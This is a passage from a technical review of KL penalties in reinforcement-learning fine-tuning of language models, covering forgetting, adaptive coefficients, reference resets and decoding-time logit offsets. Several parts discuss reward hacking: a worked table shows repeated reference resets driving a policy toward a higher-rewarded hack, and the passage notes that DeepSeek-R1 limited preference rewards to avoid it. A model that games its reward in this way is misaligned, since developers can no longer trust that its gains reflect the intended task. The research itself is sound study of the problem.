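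Longer or more aggressive training could increase both KL and forgetting without one causing the other. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which perfectly accurate labels would keep the small network closest to its starting distribution, then ran SFT on them. This "oracle" SFT forgot even less than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's results. The learned distribution therefore mattered more than the training algorithm, although the oracle test covers only the small network. The team could not explain why a larger KL on one task damages performance on others.

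### Why RL stays close without a penalty

These RL runs stayed close to their starting point without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to on-policy sampling, in which the policy learns from responses it has just written. On the chemistry task, they compared two on-policy methods, GRPO and a simpler method that learned only from the policy's own correct responses, with SFT and SimPO. SimPO learns from a fixed set of good and bad responses. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL, and forgot less. Learning from wrong answers made little difference, since the simpler on-policy method behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like SFT.

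If a policy's samples include both right and wrong answers, discarding the wrong ones leaves the right ones in their existing proportions. Of all perfectly accurate distributions, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the policy, and each RL update moves the policy toward it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, repeated updates lead to whichever of the most accurate policies is closest to the starting point. RL with no penalty therefore tends toward the same policy as RL with a very weak penalty.

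Neural networks don't meet the conditions of the proof, and real runs can differ from the proven result. For example, GX-Chen and colleagues' runs collapsed onto one of two equally rewarded numbers.

*Denser ≠ Better*, a study of training in which a model acts as its own teacher, helps explain what a penalty could add. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives the smallest reverse KL that can raise the success rate on a prompt from p_ref to p:

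p · ln(p/p_ref) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p_ref))

Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.76 nats from the starting policy. Any policy with the same success rate that isn't the closest one exceeds this minimum by its own divergence from the closest policy. In the digit example, the minimum is 0.07 nats, and the policy that nearly always answers "0" has an excess of 1.47 nats. A KL penalty can reduce the excess, but once the excess is close to zero, the policy can only move closer to the starting policy by learning less. If on-policy RL already has little excess, a penalty will do little to prevent forgetting except by limiting how much the model learns of the new task.

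### Training with and without the penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They measured the average drop in accuracy across the other tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. The table shows changes in percentage points for the two larger models, trained with GRPO at β = 0.05 or with SFT on a stronger model's answers. A negative drop is an improvement.

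| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

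Removing the KL penalty left the trade-off between gains on the trained task and losses in earlier abilities about the same, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. With the penalty on, GRPO also caused the most forgetting in those models.

A small effect from the penalty is unsurprising, because at β = 0.05 the optimal policy still multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 485 million. The comparison shows that RL doesn't usually need this penalty to avoid forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried only one value of β above zero, so their results don't show what a much stronger penalty would do.

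This fits with *RL's Razor*. How far a policy moves from the starting model can matter a great deal even if the explicit penalty does not, because the penalty is only one way to limit that distance. Fresher data can also keep SFT closer to the starting model. When Chen and colleagues had the model generate new training responses at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached high accuracy with little or no forgetting.

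Later work on other kinds of model suggests the same. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) removed the KL term from GRPO and concluded that the term was not the main reason RL resists forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models learned a series of tasks through on-policy RL with little forgetting, while switching to SFT caused severe forgetting. Removing the low-rank adapters or replacing the large pretrained model also caused severe forgetting, which suggests that on-policy data is not always enough to prevent it.

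### The two-peak picture

RL preserves earlier abilities well even though the reverse KL that it minimizes does little to stop a policy from dropping old responses. Chen and colleagues explored this with a simulation that represents a model's behavior as bell curves on a line. The target distribution has an old peak at −3, representing prior knowledge, and a smaller new peak at 3.5, representing the new task.

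A policy that is a single bell curve can cover the new peak only by stretching or by moving away from the old one. When its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under SFT and by 0.70 under RL. SFT caused slightly less forgetting, as the usual view of the two divergences would predict.

A policy with two bell curves behaves differently. One curve starts near the old peak, and the other starts at 0.5 and has to move to 3.5. SFT, which learns from samples of the new peak, first stretches the second curve and then takes probability away from the first, reducing the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. RL moves the second curve to the new peak and barely changes the first. A large language model probably resembles this case more closely, because it already has many distinct kinds of behavior. But RL also caused some forgetting when the second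 curve had to move further, so tasks far from anything the model already does may be riskier.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves related results for a mixture of an old and a new component. The optimum of SFT on new data alone gives the old component no weight. If 10% of the data comes from the old component, the optimum gives that component a weight of 10%, which helps explain why mixing in old data reduces forgetting. RL's optimum keeps the old component without any such data, but the target in the proof already includes that component. A reward for solving mathematics problems doesn't depend on how well the model translates French, so the proof doesn't guarantee that real RL will preserve translation.

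### Exceptions to the KL rule

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between forward KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. GRPO on arithmetic moved a 1B Llama model by 70.6 nats with no loss on other tasks, while a form of SFT on general knowledge moved a 1.5B Qwen model by only 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points. Differences in response length may explain part of this contrast, because KL adds up over tokens. But even within one task, a higher KL doesn't always come with more forgetting. When the Llama model learned general knowledge, the SFT run with a KL of 39.3 lost 34.6 points, and the one with a KL of 48.4 lost 28.9. Each KL estimate came from only 100 examples, so small differences between them may not mean much.

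The SFT runs with the lower KL in that comparison used correct responses from the starting model. In theory this data is ideal, because it represents the perfectly accurate policy closest to that model. The trained models still moved far from it and forgot a lot, perhaps because they trained repeatedly on a small, fixed set of responses. So good training data doesn't ensure that a model ends up near the distribution the data came from.

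Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a sharper exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Their RL model retained more old abilities than their SFT model, even though its outputs had a larger KL from the original model's. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model used for the task, compared with 52% for the SFT model. However, they measured KL on the old tasks rather than the new one, so the result doesn't directly test the rule. They also studied only one 3-billion-parameter model, and their RL run started from the SFT model.

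RL can itself cause substantial forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often used old datasets that the models had probably seen in pretraining. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts, and found that both RL and SFT caused catastrophic forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty didn't reduce the forgetting, and it made the models learn new tasks less well.

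### Penalizing drift on the old tasks

Luo and colleagues blame the prompts on which GRPO measures the KL. Those prompts come from the new task, and staying close to the reference there protects old abilities only if the old prompts are similar. They prove a bound that uses the old prompts instead. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the average reward on an old task can change by at most

√(KL/2)

where KL is the forward divergence of the new policy from the old one, per response, on the old task. At 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by no more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. It identifies the right prompts for a penalty, but it's too loose to predict how much a typical run will forget.

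Adding the usual KL penalty to SFT doesn't prevent forgetting either. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions with a reverse KL penalty computed on the new task's responses. Weak penalties had almost no effect on forgetting. Stronger ones could reduce learning of the new task without restoring the lost abilities, much as in the InstructGPT experiment.

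*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more success with penalties on a separately sampled set of prompts. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, then used RL to improve their chat responses. In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means no forgetting, and 0 means as much forgetting as without a penalty. A chat score of 100 means as much improvement as without a penalty.

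| Model size | Reverse KL, mathematics | Reverse KL, chat | Forward KL, mathematics | Forward KL, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68 | 85 | 71 | 93 |
| 1.7B | 26 | 102 | 73 | 98 |
| 4B | −340 | 78 | 45 | 102 |

The forward penalty preserved mathematical ability at every size, while the reverse penalty was unreliable. The score of −340 may exaggerate the damage, because this scale magnifies differences when the unpenalized model has forgotten little. The same coefficient also does not necessarily have the same strength in both directions, so tuning may account for some of the gap.

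The paper's own method uses a forward KL that covers only the correct responses. This penalty discourages the policy from changing the relative probabilities of those responses, but lets it produce correct responses more often. With this penalty, β clearly affected the 1.7B model. Of the three values tested, 0.1 preserved mathematical ability less well, 10 limited improvement in chat, and 1 gave the best balance.

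### Keeping what RL has taught

Later training may in turn damage a behavior learned through RL. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used GRPO to train Mistral and several Qwen2.5 models to respond safely. They then ran ordinary SFT on GSM8K mathematics problems, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL from the safety-trained model grew. At around 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats over a 200-token response, helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model.

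Larger models kept more of both at the same KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared models by accuracy instead. Their SFT models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all had to forget a lot to do well on chemistry. Both results could be true if larger models move further during training but lose less ability per nat of KL divergence.

Sabbaghi and colleagues' remedy, FRPO, changes the first round of RL. It maximizes the lowest average reward that any policy within a set KL divergence of the current one could get, which gives extra weight to low-reward responses. At the setting they used for safety, a policy that always gets a reward of 0.8 scores 0.8, while one that gets 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise scores only 0.45, even though its average reward is higher.

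One test measured how much mathematical ability a 7B model kept after further training on code. GRPO and FRPO had both brought the model to 73.0% on the MATH500 benchmark. After the code training, the GRPO model fell to 42.3% and the best FRPO model to 64.5%, though their coding scores were almost identical.

Lowering β during FRPO's safety training made the safe behavior hold up better under later fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that this happens because a policy that can move further from the reference can find solutions whose reward changes less when the policy shifts. A strong pull toward the reference could therefore make newly learned behavior easier to lose, even where it helps preserve older abilities.

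## Adaptive coefficients, annealing and moving the reference

A KL penalty that helps early in training may hinder learning later. Some recipes therefore change the penalty's coefficient, β, during training, either in response to the measured KL divergence or on a fixed schedule. Others keep β fixed and replace the reference model with a more recent copy of the policy, which researchers call a reference reset.

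### Steering toward a target KL

Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes reached quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let β vary:

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats and β starts at 0.1. If the measured KL is 15 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the next measurement is 11 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by another 1%, to about 0.103. No update can raise β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

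With this controller, the developer chooses a distance and the controller adjusts β during training to reach it. In the earlier example with three responses, a target of 1.67 nats would give a β of 0.2. If every reward were ten times as large, β would settle at 2 and the policy would be the same. The controller is therefore useful for fair comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues aimed a set of runs at 8 nats and found that a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated human choices worked nearly as well as the true reward.

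The controller can overshoot. In the example above, β kept rising after the KL had fallen from 15 to 11 nats, because the KL was still above its target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run that may have gone wrong in this way. The run used PPO with an adaptive β that started at 0.05, and its reward began to fall partway through training. The paper attributes the fall to the policy drifting so far that the KL term dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger KL.

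*Pixelis* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, uses a more elaborate controller that also responds to the sum of past errors and to whether the error is growing or shrinking. Its target is a KL of 0.15 nats per token, with an intended range of 0.10 to 0.20. The paper reports that this controller settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule. A target of 0.15 nats per token still allows a total of 150 nats over a 1,000-token response.

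A target can also be too high. On the earlier problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, the optimal policy is never more than 4.6 nats from the reference. With a target of 10 nats, the controller would keep cutting β until the penalty almost vanished. The policy could then drift in ways that earned no extra reward.

### Other signals for adjusting β

*Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (Zheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE-GRPO, a method with a cruder rule. It averages the last ten KL measurements and multiplies the coefficient by 0.9 or 1.1 if the average is more than 50% away from the target. As printed, though, the rule adjusts the coefficient in the opposite direction from Ziegler and colleagues' rule. With a target of 10, the two rules compare as follows.

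| Measured KL | Ziegler and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | β × 1.02 | β × 0.9 |
| 12 | β × 1.02 | unchanged |
| 4 | β × 0.98 | β × 1.1 |

A large KL therefore weakens the penalty, which lets the KL grow further. Zheng and colleagues say the rule keeps the KL close to its target, but they also say it relaxes the constraint when the KL is too high, so the formula probably doesn't just contain a sign error. Fixed limits keep the coefficient between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. It starts this phase at the upper limit, so at first the rule can only lower it, and 44 reductions in a row would bring it to the lower limit.

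*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts the coefficient without a target KL. The method rewards a student model for choosing tokens that RL made more likely in a weaker teacher. This signal equals the teacher's original reward divided by the teacher's β, minus a constant for each prompt, according to the formula for the optimal policy. β can't be inferred from copies of a model from before and after RL, because doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimum unchanged. The right strength for the student's penalty therefore can't be calculated in advance, so the method adapts the coefficient according to whether the average signal is positive or negative.

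In preference training, β can vary from one example to the next. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates how the policy would behave at a slightly higher and slightly lower β, then picks the higher, lower or current value for each pair of responses. The average of these choices becomes the starting β for the next step. The estimate is possible because the reference model and the optimal policy at one β together determine the optimal policy at any other.

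### Annealing on a schedule

Annealing usually means starting with a strong penalty and gradually weakening it. The optimum depends only on the final β, so the schedule makes no difference if training fully converges. Any benefit has to come from what happens during training, such as which responses the policy samples and how much variety it keeps.

The *ReToolSQL* experiment on database queries fits this account, since accuracy under a penalty that faded to zero kept improving past the point where a run without a penalty stalled. A third run with β held constant would be needed to separate the effect of lowering β from that of having a penalty at the start.

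Zheng and colleagues got better results by raising the coefficient during training. They compared a constant coefficient of 10⁻⁵ with two schedules that started at 10⁻⁷ and rose to 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵. The schedule that ended at 10⁻⁵ gave the strongest and most consistent gains in visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. They reason that a weak penalty lets the policy improve at first, and a stronger one then keeps it from drifting.

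These results point in opposite directions, but the tasks are very different. A database query either returns the right result or doesn't, and the main danger in that experiment was that the policy would stop exploring. The video policy was training against a learned reward model, so drift was the greater danger.

### Why resets resemble a smaller coefficient

A reference reset removes the accumulated penalty all at once. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum at the same β, and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round. Writing π₀ for the original reference and ∝ for "proportional to", the first two rounds give

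π₁(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(2r(x, y)/β)

Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent, so after i rounds

π_i(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(i · r(x, y)/β) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/(β/i))

This is the optimum of a single round at β/i. The rescaling constants from earlier rounds are the same for every response to a prompt, so they don't affect the final probabilities.

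In the three-response example, one round at β = 0.2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.259, 0.315 and 0.426. The second round multiplies these by 1, 12.2 and 148 and rescales them, which gives 0.004, 0.057 and 0.939. One round at β = 0.1 gives the same result.

After a reset, however, the KL in the training log measures only the change from the new reference. At the end of the second round, the policy is 0.63 nats from that reference but 4.22 nats from the original model. Adding the first round's 1.67 nats gives only 2.30, so summing the rounds doesn't recover the total either.

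Resets can also carry a policy past the point where the penalty was helping. In the earlier example with a common wrong answer, a rare intended answer and an even rarer hack with a higher reward, repeated rounds at β = 0.2 would have these optima:

| Rounds completed | Ordinary wrong answers | Intended answer | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 83.8% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
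| 4 | 0% | 4.3% | 95.7% |

Resetting the reference once would help a lot here, but doing it three times would be disastrous. Annealing the KL coefficient from 0.2 to 0.05 would carry the same risk. With resets, each new reference also contains more of the hack, so the penalty increasingly preserves the behavior it was meant to prevent.

### Where summarization runs depart from the formula

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets have any effect that a smaller β can't produce. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A gold reward model replaced human labelers, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and also scored the final summaries. In most of the experiments, the reset runs replaced the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored a policy's summary above a reference summary.

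| Model | Before RL | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points, and the smallest Pythia model with resets beat a Pythia model nearly three times its size. Resets made little or no difference to the larger Qwen model. The researchers tuned β for both methods on the Pythia models, so a badly chosen penalty probably doesn't explain the gap between the methods on those models.

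A more direct test compared two Pythia 1B runs, one at β = 0.06 and one at β = 0.3 with resets. Five converged rounds at 0.3 have the same optimum as one round at 0.06. By step 1,200, the two runs had similar rewards from the reward model used in training, roughly as the formula predicts. But the run with resets had a much higher gold reward, and no fixed β matched the resets.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried a schedule that kept the original reference but used β/i in round i. In theory, each round then has the same optimum as the corresponding round with resets. The schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets.

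The formula describes where each round ends, but lowering β and resetting the reference can take the policy there by different paths. In the three-response example, the first round at β = 0.2 shifts the log-odds of C against A by 5. If the schedule then lowers β to 0.1, the penalty for departing from the old reference offsets 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, of C's reward advantage of 1. Resetting the reference instead reduces this offset to zero, so the policy moves faster at first. But β is still 0.2, so each further step away from the new reference increases the offset by twice as much as it would under the schedule.

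The type of penalty may also matter. Ackermann and colleagues added the penalty to the loss. GRPO's usual k3 estimator, when used there, doesn't have the optimum used in the proof. In a two-response problem where the reference gives the rewarded answer half the time, two rounds with k3 in the loss at β = 0.2 bring that answer to 98.5%, but one round at β = 0.1 brings it to only 95.2%. Resets and schedules could therefore have different optima even if every round converged. This could explain some of the difference between the methods, but it doesn't obviously explain why the gold reward differed so much when the training reward was similar.

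### The flat-optimum explanation

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work by guiding the policy toward flat optima, where small changes to the weights barely reduce the reward. In a Pythia 1B run, the reward gradient grew sharply after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank and sharpness fell, measured as the largest drop in reward from 32 random changes to the weights. The reward model also became better at predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's summaries. The next round therefore started in a region where the reward model was more accurate, and the new reference kept the policy near that region, which a smaller β with the old reference does not do.

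If this explanation is right, a reset should come well after the reward stops rising, because that is when the gradient falls. Longer rounds did generally give a better trade-off between gold reward and KL, but rounds of 400 steps took too much compute to use throughout.

The evidence for flatness is mostly a correlation within training runs, and the supporting proof relies on assumptions that fit text poorly, so flatness might accompany good summaries without causing them. Stronger evidence comes from other experiments, where penalizing the gradient directly also reduced hacking.

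Resets did less well in the early-stopped runs on general instructions. A 0.5B model had a win rate of 17.4% with resets and 16.9% with an ordinary KL penalty, compared with 27.1% and 27.6% for a 1.5B model and 49.2% and 52.8% for a 3B model. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5B experiment with different seeds, resets beat the ordinary penalty only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. If resets mainly protect against an unreliable reward model, they should help most when the reward model is weak, so this result is surprising. Early stopping may have left too little time for several full rounds, and three repetitions are too few to settle the question.

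### Resets in long reasoning runs

Ackermann and colleagues took the idea of resetting the reference from ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged RL on reasoning tasks. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the KL term can grow until it overwhelms the reward. ProRL used resets to let learning continue, a simpler purpose than finding flat optima.

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA describe such a recipe for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained in eight stages on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they often replaced the reference with a recent policy and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients. Extending the first stage without a reset led to a sharp drop in coding scores, while scores kept improving in the second stage, which started with a reset. Over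 the whole training run, average scores rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles, although part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format.

The recipe doesn't show what the new reference contributed, because every reset also cleared the optimizer, and later stages changed the training data, the reward, the number of samples per problem or the maximum response length. β was also only 0.0001. At that strength, a per-token k3 penalty can be as large as a typical GRPO reward signal only when the policy samples a token that it has made about 10,000 times less likely than it was under the reference. Such tokens occasionally appear in a long run and could cause sudden spikes in the KL, but clearing the optimizer might have done as much as the new reference to restore stability.

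The penalty had some effect even at this strength. In a separate comparison, *Scaling Up RL* reports that entropy fell sharply with β = 0 and less sharply with β = 0.0001. The team kept the penalty because their model had already learned to write out its reasoning before RL, which is much the same reason Lambert gives.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced the reference on a fixed schedule. It trained R1-Zero directly from a base model with β = 0.001, copying the latest policy into the reference every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If each of the 26 rounds had converged, the final optimum would have been the same as with the original reference and a β of about 0.00004. The penalty could slow the policy within a round, but it put almost no limit on how far the policy could move from the base model over the whole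 run.

Clipping wasn't much of a limit either, at least in R1, the model that followed R1-Zero. In its first RL stage, the clipping rule allowed a token's probability to rise elevenfold within a batch, because tighter limits discarded too much of the gradient. The developers tried to prevent reward hacking partly by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the second RL stage, after finding that longer training on them could lead to it.

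Zhang and colleagues also periodically updated the reference in their corrected policy-gradient algorithms, but they made several other changes too. None of these three projects tested reference updates in isolation.

### Moving the reference in preference training and video generation

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, did compare fixed and moving references directly, but in DPO and two related methods that learn from a fixed set of preferences. Their version of DPO, called TR-DPO, updates the reference in one of two ways. A hard update copies the policy into the reference after a set number of steps. A soft update happens at every step and moves the reference's weights part of the way toward the policy's:

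new reference weights = α · policy weights + (1 − α) · old reference weights

At α = 0.6, one of the paper's main settings, the reference would trail the policy by less than one training step if the policy's weights moved at a steady rate. A soft update like this limits how fast the policy moves but does almost nothing to keep it near the original model.

Updating the reference in DPO also changes how much each pair of responses counts in training, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates better than the reference does. The weight is 0.5 when the policy equals the reference and falls to 0.018 once β times the change in the pair's log-odds reaches 4. A hard update restores it to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this helps with a common problem in DPO, where the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely and unrelated text becomes more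 likely. In a small simulation repeated with 100 seeds, ordinary DPO made unrelated text more likely, while TR-DPO made it less likely.

On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. The results on TL;DR summaries were less consistent. With hard updates, a 6.9B Pythia model beat its DPO counterpart 49.4% of the time and lost 41.0%, but a 12B model won 42.0% and lost 45.6%.

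Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained 2.8B models at several values of β and measured their KL from the original SFT model. At low KL, fixed and moving references gave similar quality, as judged by GPT-4. As KL rose, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference, and lowering β did not bring it up to the best results from a moving one. This agrees with Ackermann and colleagues' finding for GRPO, but the cause is probably different. In GRPO, the reward keeps influencing training even when the policy already separates two responses well. Ackermann and colleagues also found that TR-DPO raised or lowered DPO's win rates by less than two points on their summarization task.

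SAGE-GRPO combines two moving references. One penalty pulls the video model toward a copy of itself that is replaced every few steps, and another pulls it toward the policy from the previous step. The table shows SAGE-GRPO's overall reward scores with different penalties. The original model scored 0.07.

| Training reward | No KL penalty | Fixed reference | Two moving references |
|---|---|---|---|
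| All qualities weighted equally | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Match to prompt weighted double | −0.12 | 0.29 | 0.81 |

The moving references did far better than a fixed reference with one set of reward weights and no better with the other. Changing the weights also took the unpenalized run from well above the original model to below it, so either the method is very sensitive to the reward or individual runs vary a lot.

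### Whether a moving reference allows deeper change

A reset clearly permits a larger change in outputs, since the policy can move away from a new reference in every round. It is harder to tell from these experiments whether the network changes more deeply, because the reported measurements all describe what a model produces. *Scaling Up RL* tracks scores, entropy, response length and KL. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores, longer responses and a sudden increase in the word "wait" during reasoning. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured quality, variety and KL, and Zheng and colleagues measured video quality and variation in reward.

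Ackermann and colleagues' sharpness test comes closest to examining the network's internals, because it changes the weights and records how much the reward falls, but it doesn't measure how far RL moved the weights or whether RL created new features. It is more relevant to how hard a learned behavior is to remove. If random changes to the weights barely reduce the reward, the behavior might also survive further training. Sabbaghi and colleagues' FRPO relies on a similar idea and made learned abilities last longer. But random changes are much gentler than fine-tuning on a new task, which pushes the weights in a consistent direction, and Ackermann and colleagues did not retrain their summarization models to test what would survive.

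A fair test of whether moving the reference deepens the change would compare policies trained with fixed and moving references at the same KL from the original model. Otherwise, a larger internal change after resets might only reflect a larger KL from the original model. An adaptive controller could keep the two KLs equal if it measured them from the original model rather than from the latest reference.

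## Whether the learned change can be reproduced by adjusting outputs

Researchers can study the depth of a change without looking inside the network by keeping the reference model fixed and adjusting its logits as it generates text. If the adjusted model behaves like the trained one, they can treat the change from RL as an output offset.

Every model passes the simplest version of this test, because adding some offset to a model's output logits can turn it into any other model with the same vocabulary. The theory of the KL penalty doesn't make the test harder, because every fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β times its own log ratio to the reference model. The test becomes informative when the offset has to work in a new setting. Researchers have rescaled an offset from one β to imitate training at another, added a small model's offset to a large model, and looked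 for offsets that matter at only a few positions in a response.

### Imitating another β without retraining

Developers usually look for a good β by training several models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, need only one trained model and its reference. Their method, DeRa, runs both models at every token and mixes their logits:

mixed logits = λ · trained logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits

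This is the same as adding λ times the offset to the reference logits. If the model was trained with a KL penalty of strength β, the mixture approximates a model trained with strength β/λ. For a model trained with β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 approximates training with β = 0.2, and λ = 2 approximates training with β = 0.05.

The rule comes from the formula for the optimal policy. Dividing β by λ raises exp(r/β) to the power λ, and exp(r/β) is proportional to the optimal policy's probability divided by the reference's, so

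π*(β/λ) ∝ π_ref · (π*(β) / π_ref)^λ

This rule is exact for whole responses if the trained model has reached its optimum. But there are far too many possible responses to rescale them all, so DeRa applies the rule one token at a time. This is approximate because the right offset for a token is its soft value divided by β, and the soft value itself changes with β.

In the earlier three-response example, "Yes" has a soft value of 0.56 at β = 1 and 0.78 at β = 0.1. Suppose the reference is equally likely to begin with "Maybe", which always leads to a reward of 0.6. At β = 1, "Maybe" has a slightly higher soft value than "Yes". Multiplying the offsets by 10 amplifies the preference for "Maybe", so the mixture picks "Yes" in only 41% of responses that begin with either word. The optimal model at β = 0.1 would pick "Yes" in 85% of them, because the weak penalty would let it reliably follow "Yes"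 with the best continuation.

### How closely the mixture matches retrained models

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa on a toy task that rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. The mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. They then trained a model at β = 0.1 to summarize Reddit posts, used DeRa to imitate training at values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained models at those values for comparison. The two sets of models had similar win rates on 1,000 test posts, as judged by Google's PaLM 2. In both sets, a β below 0.1 worked better than the original 0.1.

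The mixture matched the retrained model less closely on a finer measure, which was how often each model gave a higher average log probability to the summary that people preferred. Their results on this measure diverged as λ rose above 1. Large values of λ could also ruin the text. When the task was to rewrite a list of arguments as prose, λ = 5 produced verbatim copying with stray fragments mixed in.

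Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, was trained with DPO at β = 0.1, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 36.5% to 12.7%. DeRa's mixtures suggested that doubling β would barely affect chat quality, so Liu and colleagues retrained the model at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 for chat, against 7.37 for the original, and its mathematics accuracy was 30.0%. Doubling β therefore avoided nearly three quarters of the loss, although this compares only one pair of models.

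Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues tried mixing the models' weights, but the results were worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to match the two models' mixed output distribution.

The match on summaries suggests that lowering β mostly amplified one learned change, at least as far as a judge could tell. It gives little evidence about how complicated that change was, because DeRa still runs the whole trained network to compute the offset.

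### Borrowing the offset from a smaller model

A harder test takes the offset from a different network. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, proposed this combination:

large base logits + (small tuned logits − small base logits)

The researchers called the method emulated fine-tuning. With Llama and Falcon models, it achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy gained by replacing the small tuned model with a large tuned one. The reverse combination, with a small base and an offset from large models, improved helpfulness more. GPT-4 judged both qualities. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether a response contained a factual error, but when the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was usually right.

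In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same formula, which they called proxy-tuning, on standard benchmarks. They added the offset from 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to the 70-billion-parameter base model. For the first three rows of the table, the tuned models had been through both SFT and RLHF. For the last row, the tuned models had been trained further on code. All scores are percentages.

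| Test | Small tuned model | Large base | Large base plus offset | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| True and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
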